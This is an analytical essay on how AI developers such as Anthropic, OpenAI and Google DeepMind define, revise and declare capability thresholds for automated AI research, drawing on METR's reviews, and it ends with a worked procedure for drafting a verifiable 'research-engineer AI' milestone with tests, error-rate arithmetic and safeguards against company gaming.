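The threshold in version 3.0 could be read as being about the speed of progress or about how much researchers get done. Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that it meant the speed of progress, and that it reworded the threshold in April after readers pointed out the ambiguity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers' work has to speed up about tenfold for overall progress to double and stay doubled, because research also depends on computing power for experiments and each new improvement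 is harder to find than the last. This estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up from internal models. If doubled productivity had been enough, the company would have crossed the threshold well before its overall progress doubled.

The July change made the threshold harder to meet. Suppose progress would have slowed to 60% of its fastest earlier rate as the easy improvements ran out, but AI's help raises it to 120%. That is twice the rate without AI, which passes the April comparison, but only 1.2 times the fastest earlier rate, which fails the July one. Anthropic also required that continuing the trend "seems likely" to bring even greater acceleration, where the April text had only said it "could". The company reasoned that a constant overall pace is a poor sign of runaway self-improvement, because AI may only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere.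 It acknowledged that this kind of threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Expected speed-ups counted even before these revisions, because in 2025 the detailed definition already covered acceleration that Anthropic had "observed or projected". This is reasonable because stronger security can take many months to build, and a company that waits for proof will start too late. In Dafoe's terms, counting expected speed-ups makes the indicator more likely to be reached when the event is near, but also makes false alarms more likely. Expectations are also much harder for outsiders to check than measurements.

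### How close was Anthropic in the summer of 2026?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible".

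The evaluator METR read both versions. It calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought that the public report understated the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

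"Less than two" was accurate, but it did not show that the estimate was 1.97, which is 1.5% below the threshold. Any measurement of AI progress has far more uncertainty than that. The company might already have crossed the threshold, and a reader of the public version would have had no reason to suspect it.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if testing could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, the company would "act as though" the model had passed it. Under the 2026 wording, the threshold is met only "if we determine" that it is, so doubt no longer counts in favour of precautions. With a central estimate just below two, Anthropic would have struggled to show that the model was far enough below the threshold to satisfy the earlier rule.

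In a May review, METR (2026) had also criticised the company's previous risk report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions too coarse to reveal much about the level of risk.

### METR's assessment in November

On 5 November METR published a much larger study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

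METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It described the estimate as very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

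| Measurement | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Index scores for Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by the usual rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend, but only the company and the evaluators it gives access to can test those models.

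METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress was 1.9 times as fast and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have brought it to about 1.7 times. The threshold could still be met, because the policy requires only that automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling. The result therefore depends heavily on how "substantially" is interpreted.

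Most readers can't check all the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

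The reason for the redactions is believable. Details of how a company doubled its rate of progress would help competitors, and publishing them might increase the danger the threshold is meant to detect. But a company could give the same reason to hide embarrassing evidence, and the public couldn't tell which it was doing. METR's access and its right to disclose the redactions are valuable because METR can tell. Sarma and colleagues had expected AI companies to be reluctant to share such figures at all.

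Outside reviewers do not always get this much access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers had only the internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and it made no redactions. The number of redactions is a poor guide to a company's openness, because a reviewer who sees less secret data leaves the company less to redact.

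Cotra, who works at METR but had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted version, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Her conclusion is reasonable on METR's central estimate, but the interval for the index starts at 1.5. Better measurement may not settle such cases soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment and colleagues, 2026), METR's review of public models two weeks later, found that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

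### The declaration of 10 November

Anthropic declared the threshold met in the documents for its sale of shares to the public. Zinner compared the successive versions:

- **26 October:** Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred".
- **2 November:** It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
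- **10 November:** It had determined that it met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and by how fast it was progressing overall. The determination did not rest on what the company had observed from current models.

The day before the declaration, Anthropic released documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, stating that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the declaration, which covers the company's research as a whole rather than a single model. Anthropic also followed its own policy, which allows a declaration based on expectations alone.

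Outsiders can check little in the declaration because Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The evidence METR could not publish also included forecasts for future models. If progress at Anthropic is only 1.6 times the old rate in late 2027, nobody will be able to say for certain whether the forecast was wrong. A declaration based on expectations would be much more informative if it included a date and a number.

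It is also unclear how much the declaration requires. Anthropic has to pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and log all critical AI development work so that AI systems can search the records for threats. It also has to be better at getting around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met a version of that last goal, for biological weapons, on 6 October, so at least one of the measures was in place before the declaration.

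Other duties depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which applies to a *model* that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must see the private version and publish a commentary. But Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold without naming a model, and said that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Read literally, the policy could mean that no model is "highly capable" yet and that outside review is still optional, though the rule's purpose suggests that review should be compulsory now. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

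### Were the revisions fair?

A revision looks fair when the reason for it predates the result, the same standard applies to convenient and inconvenient results, and the old verdict stays on record. All of Anthropic's revisions do well on the third sign, because the company keeps old versions online with a log of changes. Their record on the first two is mixed.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required the company to protect models against sophisticated employees. Eight days later Anthropic released its first model under that standard. The company argued that too few employees could steal a model to make much difference to the risk. That may be true, but the argument would have been more convincing a year earlier, when waiting for objections would not have hurt the company.

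Anthropic's removal of the entry-level researcher threshold in February 2026 is harder to judge. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that its Opus 4.6 model did not cross that threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Dropping a threshold just as models approach it looks like goalpost shifting, but Anthropic had admitted the problem publicly while the threshold was still in force. It had also promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its models whether or not they crossed the threshold, which covered much of what the threshold would have required. The new policy kept those reports and added a separate threshold for models in a position to commit sabotage.

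The same rewrite changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold, and critics have a stronger case here. The original policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's own commitment at the research threshold is to pursue the relevant goals on its public roadmap.

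Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. An employee defending the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones, so the reason predates the result. The employee also concedes that it was easy to think the promise was binding. Anthropic got credit for seeming to have made a binding promise for more than two years, so its critics have a fair complaint even if the new policy is wiser.

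Some revisions lowered a threshold in one respect and raised it in another. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" capable groups cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The revised version lowers the threshold by covering damage comparable to COVID-19's, but probably also raises it by requiring that AI can stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic explained only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern", which doesn't make clear which change mattered more, or whether a particular model would have met the old version and not the new one.

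The July 2026 change made the research threshold harder to meet and took effect a week before the date on which METR thought a crossing plausible. The timing gives reason for suspicion, but four months later Anthropic declared that it had met the stricter threshold, which a company determined to avoid that finding would not have done.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also changed their thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and said it would address it through its usage rules. It had already rated one of its models, o1, "medium" for persuasion, so critics could say that it dropped the category as its models improved. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a very similar ability. OpenAI's choice may have been honest, but Google DeepMind's shows that it was possible to include such an ability.

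In 2025, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The objection that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite depends on what competitors do applies to this clause too.

### Who decides, and what the verdict costs

| Regime | Who writes the threshold | Who tests | Who declares | Who may amend | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
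| EU AI Act | EU legislators | The developer | The developer notifies; the Commission can designate | The Commission can change the number | Risk assessment, security and incident reports, backed by fines |
| California's SB 53 | Legislature for computing power; companies for ability | The developer | The developer | Legislature for the law; companies for their frameworks | A public safety framework and incident reports, backed by civil penalties |
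| Anthropic | The company | The company, with some outside review | The company | Its board, after consulting a trust | The company's own plans and, in some cases, outside review |
| OpenAI | The company | The company, with some outside testing | Its leadership, on internal advice | The company | Safeguards before release, or during development at "critical" |
| Google DeepMind | The company | The company, with some outside testing | The company | The company | A review of the safety case, and tighter security |

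In every row, the developer does most of the testing, and only the EU lets an outsider overrule the developer's verdict. Of the three companies, Anthropic does the most on paper to separate testing from judging the results. Its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. However, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members may not directly hold Anthropic stock, approves the choice of outside reviewers and can request a review. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publicly criticise the verdict but can't change it.

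SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, which can make a company's promise a legal duty. That duty doesn't automatically extend to every safety document. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so breaking the policy would not in itself break the law.

Companies have an incentive to understate capability in these verdicts, whereas in advertising they have an incentive to overstate it. Someone selling a research assistant with a measured speed-up of 1.97 would round it up to two. A company that must take expensive precautions at two has a reason to call it less than two, as Anthropic did in August. The same company can do both, as Tesla did when it described its driving software as more capable to buyers than to regulators. A rule that relies on a company's own announcement therefore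 needs different protection depending on whether the announcement brings in customers or obligations.

Anthropic faced both pressures when it made its November declaration. Investors may pay more for a company whose research is accelerating, but a company selling shares can also be sued for omitting a serious risk. The threat of lawsuits may explain why the clearest statement about the threshold appeared in a document for investors.

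The declaration also carried lighter obligations than before. Under the 2025 policy, dramatic acceleration would have required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop governments from stealing the models. By November 2026, Anthropic recommended roughly that level of security for the industry but committed itself only to pursuing research towards it. Lighter consequences make it easier for a company to admit that it has crossed a threshold, but the admission then protects people less. Harsher consequences would need an adjudicator who doesn't pay for the precautions.

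## A drafting procedure, worked through on one threshold

Research engineers write and run the code behind AI experiments. A claim that AI can do their work would matter to investors, regulators and the engineers themselves, and companies have begun to make claims close to it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. As Gear Live (2026) pointed out, OpenAI set and defined the goal, measured its own progress and published the result.

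A definition that outsiders could rely on might begin as a loose sentence:

> Version 1: AI can do the work of a research engineer at a leading AI company.

Familiar words like these can still be ambiguous. Gil describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. The bettors hadn't settled what counted as a restaurant, as selling or as "regularly". They needed an arbiter, and even the arbiter wasn't certain of the ruling.

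### Purpose and trigger

The drafter should first decide what will happen once someone declares the milestone reached, because this determines which mistakes matter most. Suppose the drafter is a regulator who worries that AI companies will lose track of what their systems are doing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an "oversight gap" between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more code to check while leaving fewer people who know the code well enough to find errors. A sensible response to reaching the milestone is therefore an outside review of how the company supervises its AI.

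> Version 2: A developer must admit outside safety reviewers within 60 days of a ruling that its AI system can do the work of a research engineer at a leading AI company.

A review costs much less than a halt to training, so the regulator can accept a few false alarms, but not many, because qualified reviewers are scarce.

### People, tasks, cost, time and help

Aguilera Briones notes that "better than the average human" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. Version 2 also leaves these unstated.

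The choice of people can change the result a lot. METR, which times people on software tasks to measure how hard the tasks are, hires skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. But these professionals have never seen the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who has worked on the same code for a year may be much faster. Since the claim is about a company's own staff, the draft uses research engineers with at least a year at the company. "Leading" is easier to define, by naming the companies.

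The mix of tasks matters even more, because whoever chooses it can decide whether the threshold is met. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. If a job were 80% checks and 20% inference code, they would succeed at 0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 25%, or about 68% of it. With the shares reversed, they would succeed at about 36%.

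The author also has to decide which parts of the job to include. OpenAI uses a scheme from Epoch AI to sort its research work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The draft covers the engineering part of design, along with building, running and analysing. It leaves out deciding what to research, although some engineers help with that.

The tasks should be drawn at random from all the work engineers do, because people tend to give agents tasks they expect the agents to finish. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them in October, up from 23% in March. But the mix of tasks had changed, so part of the rise may reflect better choices about what to delegate.

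The threshold needs a cost limit because a company could otherwise qualify by spending very large sums on every task. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at list prices, which comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, on top of the researcher's salary. A time limit will rarely matter, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

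Human help matters much more. Over six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI had defined an intern as a system that works "under human direction", so this is compatible with its claim, but it would surprise anyone who took the claim to mean unsupervised work. The draft limits help to 5% of the time the task takes a person, or 24 minutes for an eight-hour task. That is enough for a manager to answer a few questions but not for someone to rewrite the code.

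> Version 3: … a ruling that its AI system completes research-engineering tasks at least as often and at least as well as engineers with a year or more at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Each task takes such an engineer half a day to five days. The system must cost no more than the engineer, take no longer, and receive human help for no more than 5% of the engineer's time.

### What METR's time horizon can and can't measure

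Version 3 describes the target capability fairly well, but nobody can observe it directly, so the draft needs indicators. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time *t*:

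P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b ln t)))

The 50% horizon, e^(a/b), is the value of *t* at which the model has an even chance of success. The 80% horizon is e^((a − 1.39)/b). With the invented values a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, and time in hours, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. An employer would probably care more about the 80% horizon.

A horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. A 50% horizon describes average success on tasks of that length, so the model may not have an even chance at each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks close to that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average doesn't show whether the tasks it always fails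 are an essential part of the job.

The measure is also imprecise for strong models. In Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. If a rule required eight hours, the model would pass on the central estimate and fail on the lower end of the interval. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and METR (2026) found that leaving them out cut this model's horizon by 40%, to roughly seven hours, so it would fail even on the central estimate. The drop shows how much the estimate depends on a handful of tasks. It isn't evidence of cheating, since METR thought the high scores on public tasks were legitimate. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it added much longer tasks in November.

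The tasks are tidier than real work. METR designs them so that a computer can score them, and it has found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those from OpenAI's and Google's data on real work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index rather than METR's direct measurements. Real assignments may also include some that nobody could complete, so the draft compares the system with engineers on the same tasks, where an impossible assignment counts against both.

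### Four indicators

A suite like METR's is still useful as one test among several. The draft uses four tests, chosen so that their errors are likely to have different causes.

| Test | What the system must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Work trial | Succeed at 600 real tasks about as often as the engineers did | The company holds the records |
| Long-task suite | Have an 80% horizon of at least eight hours on unpublished tasks, even at the lower end of the interval | The tasks are tidier than real work |
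| Design test | Design experiments and evaluations that specialists find useful as often as they do engineers' designs | Specialists disagree |
| Replacement trial | Replace half the engineers on some teams for three months without slowing the teams down | Few teams, many other influences |

For the work trial, the company's engineers have finished the tasks, so the testers restore the code to its earlier state and give the system the same brief. Graders then judge both results without knowing which is which. The number of tasks depends on how often the trial may be wrong. Suppose the limit is 5% of the time, both when the system equals the engineers and when it succeeds 10 percentage points less often. The pass mark is then halfway between, at five points below the engineers' success rate. If both succeed at about half the tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n), and 1.645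 standard errors must be no more than five points. That requires about 540 tasks. With 100 tasks, the trial would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

The design test covers work that a computer can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a METR trial in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

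The replacement trial tests whether a company can do without its engineers. OpenAI surveyed 101 people on a hypothetical version, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months' access to the best agents. But nobody had to make the trade, and people can misjudge what they could manage without.

### Combining the four tests

Suppose each test is right 95% of the time, both for systems that can do the work and for systems that can't, and that the tests' errors are independent. A rule that requires all four detects a real case with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A rule that accepts any one gives a false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. For three of four, the chance of detection is

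4 × 0.95³ × 0.05 + 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.986

and the chance of a false alarm is

4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0005.

| Tests the system must pass | Real cases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 81% | 0.0006% |
| At least three | 98.6% | 0.05% |
| At least two | 99.95% | 1.4% |
| Any one | 99.999% | 18.5% |

The three-of-four rule's error rates look excellent, and better than any single test's in both directions, but they depend on the tests' errors being independent. Suppose that in 4% of cases where a system can't do the work, it passes all four tests because its developer trained it on material close to them. Suppose too that the remaining errors are independent and rare enough that each test still gives false alarms 5% of the time. Checking the tests one by one would reveal nothing wrong, but the three-of-four rule would now give false alarms 4% of the time, about 80 times as often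 as before.

If 10% of the systems submitted can do the work and the tests' errors are independent, a system that passes has a 99.6% chance of being capable. With the shared errors, that chance falls to 73%. One test alone would give 68%, so the other three add very little. Even if the tests share a failure in only 1% of cases, the false alarm rate rises to about 1%.

The author should ask what single event could make several tests wrong together, because adding more tests of the same kind would not help. Training on the tests is one such event, so the draft uses unpublished suites and tasks completed after the model's training ended. A company that controls the data behind every test could also lower all the results at once. The replacement trial is valuable because training on past answers helps least there.

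> Version 4 adds that the system meets the definition if it passes at least three of the four tests on tasks that were not available during its training.

### Cases, sources and dates

A short list of examples can settle arguments that general wording leaves open.

| Case | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A system made of several models and ordinary software | Yes, if the company uses them together |
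| A system the company uses but doesn't sell | Yes |
| A system that only monitors training runs | No, however well it does so |
| An engineer picks the best of 20 attempts | Only if choosing takes less than the permitted help |
| Agents run for more hours than the staff work | No, because this measures activity |

The last case is real. By August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that the company had not shown that this produced 3.1 times as much science.

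The draft then has to name its sources. The work trial uses the company's task records, and the long-task test uses METR's suite. If METR stops updating the suite or models become too capable for it to measure, the test can use any other unpublished set of tasks with measured human times.

The adjudicator is a panel of three people who don't work for an AI company, don't own shares in one and don't bet on the outcome. The studies of disputed forecasting questions show why the rule against betting is needed. The panel has 60 days to rule. A company may keep technical details secret, but the panel publishes the result of every test and notes where secrecy affected it.

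The definition also needs an expiry date, because models may soon outgrow the tasks used to test them. According to Cotra, the length of software task that the best models could complete doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Growth was faster in the nine months to January 2026, at about sixfold according to METR (2026). At that pace, a suite whose longest tasks take 16 hours would soon need tasks of nearly 100 hours. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, but by early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

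> Version 5 adds: This 2027 edition expires on 31 December 2027. A change applies only to systems submitted after it, and for one year the panel also reports each verdict under the old text. Only a system that has passed may carry the name "research-engineer AI (2027)".

The rule on the name follows the approach of the UK's protected terms for self-driving vehicles.

### Three attacks on the draft

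Before anyone relies on a draft, people with opposing interests should try to find flaws in it. Gil suggests paying a bounty for each one, as Polymarket has done with rewards of hundreds of dollars.

Under Version 5, a seller could qualify by passing the three easiest tests, even if its system failed the work trial, the test closest to the actual job. Requiring a pass on the work trial and any two of the other tests prevents this. If errors are independent, the change lowers detection from 98.6% to about 94.3% and slightly reduces false alarms, to 0.04%. The seller could also keep retrying, since a system with a 5% chance of passing a test by luck has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The milestone should therefore require sellers to register every attempt in advance and allow only one every six months. The seller might also submit a special system that no customer can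 buy, so the name must apply only to the exact version tested.

A company that wants to deny the milestone has an advantage because it holds most of the evidence. It could refuse to hand over its task records, submit a weaker system than the one its engineers use, or add pointless human approvals until every task exceeds the limit on help. The panel should therefore choose the system the engineers use most and count only help that changed the result. If the company withholds a test result, the panel should treat that test as passed for the purpose of the review but failed for the purpose of the product name, so that the company doesn't benefit from withholding it.

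Even an honest summary can treat missing data as a negative answer. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had counted one missing survey response as a "no", although METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low.

The company's best argument would be that the job has changed. A system measured against people's current work might never catch up, as with the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog similarly objects to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs", since having AI changes what work a company does. The draft can fix the share of each kind of task at its 2025 level and draw new examples of each kind. Statisticians track prices in the same way, with a fixed basket of goods, and in both cases the fixed mix slowly stops resembling what people do.

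A critic who wants to move the milestone might say, after a system passes, that real research engineers also decide which experiments are worth running. The draft explicitly excludes that work, so the critic would be proposing a different milestone. It would help to ask known sceptics, before any testing, which results would change their minds. Some would refuse to answer, but that would also be informative. Naam's criticism is fairer because it cites data on real work that became available only recently, and the work trial tests it properly.

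### The repaired draft

The table gives the final rules and what supports each of them.

| Rule | Rests on |
|---|---|
| A ruling triggers an outside safety review within 60 days | Judgement |
| The comparison is with engineers of at least a year's service | Judgement, though METR's work suggests that familiarity with a project matters |
| Tasks come at random from all the work, in 2025 proportions | Evidence that the mix changes the score; the choice of 2025 is judgement |
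| Help is limited to 5% of the engineer's time | Evidence that agents often need help; the figure is judgement |
| The system must pass the work trial and two other tests | Arithmetic, using assumed error rates |
| A withheld result counts as a pass for the review and a failure for the name | Judgement about incentives |
| The panel has no financial stake | Evidence that voters in disputed markets often held bets |
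| The edition expires after a year | Evidence that models outgrow test suites; the period is judgement |
| Only systems that pass may use the name | Evidence from Tesla's product names |

Several problems remain that no wording can fix. The 95% figures are assumptions, and nobody can check them until many systems have passed or failed and their real abilities are known. The people best qualified for the panel have often worked for an AI company or hope to. The panel also depends on the company for evidence. A law could force the company to open its records, but the public would still have to trust the panel's account of them. Finally, someone has to decide which parts of the job matter, and reasonable people will disagree.

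### When to publish a graded measure

A graded measure is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict when nobody has to act at one particular point. Anthropic has published such a measure for its AI research and development work. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. A reader learns more from these figures than from a statement that Claude hasn't replaced Anthropic's engineers. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so an outsider should check a sample.

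Equal steps on a graded measure may not be equal steps in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A graded measure can show that one system is ahead of another, but the claim that it is twice as capable needs a separate argument.

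When different abilities call for different responses, several thresholds work better than one. AI that can monitor training runs unaided might warrant better records of what it did, while AI that can also design useful experiments might warrant an outside review. Models currently do much better on work a computer can score than on work that needs judgement, so a single threshold would trigger the better records too late or the outside review too early.

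### One capability, three texts

The same capability also needs different wording for different uses, because a mistake costs different people different things.

| | Product label | Early-warning trigger | Forecast question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst mistake | Approving a system that can't do the work | Missing a real case | An outcome nobody can determine |
| Tests required | All four | Any two | One published ruling |
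| Missing result | Failure | Pass | Use the fallback source, or annul |
| What it covers | The exact version on sale | Systems in use or expected within six months | Events before a fixed date |

If a product label requires a system to pass all four tests, about one in five deserving systems will fail on the first attempt. The seller can try again later, but a customer who relied on a false label might already have dismissed an engineer. An early-warning trigger should require passing only two of the tests. This raises the false-alarm rate, to about 1.4% if errors are independent, but a late warning may be useless. For the same reason, the trigger should cover expected systems, as Anthropic's research threshold does.

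A forecast question needs an outcome that strangers can check. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have a team of the world's best without any AI. This definition is vivid, and forecasters can build models around it, but a forecasting platform would struggle to resolve the question because a company is unlikely to face that choice or to reveal honestly what it would choose.

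A better question would be "Will the panel rule by 31 December 2027 that a system has met the 2027 edition?" This has a clear answer, but it could be "no" merely because no company applied or nobody paid for the panel. So the question should be void if the panel hasn't ruled on at least one system from each of the three named companies by that date.
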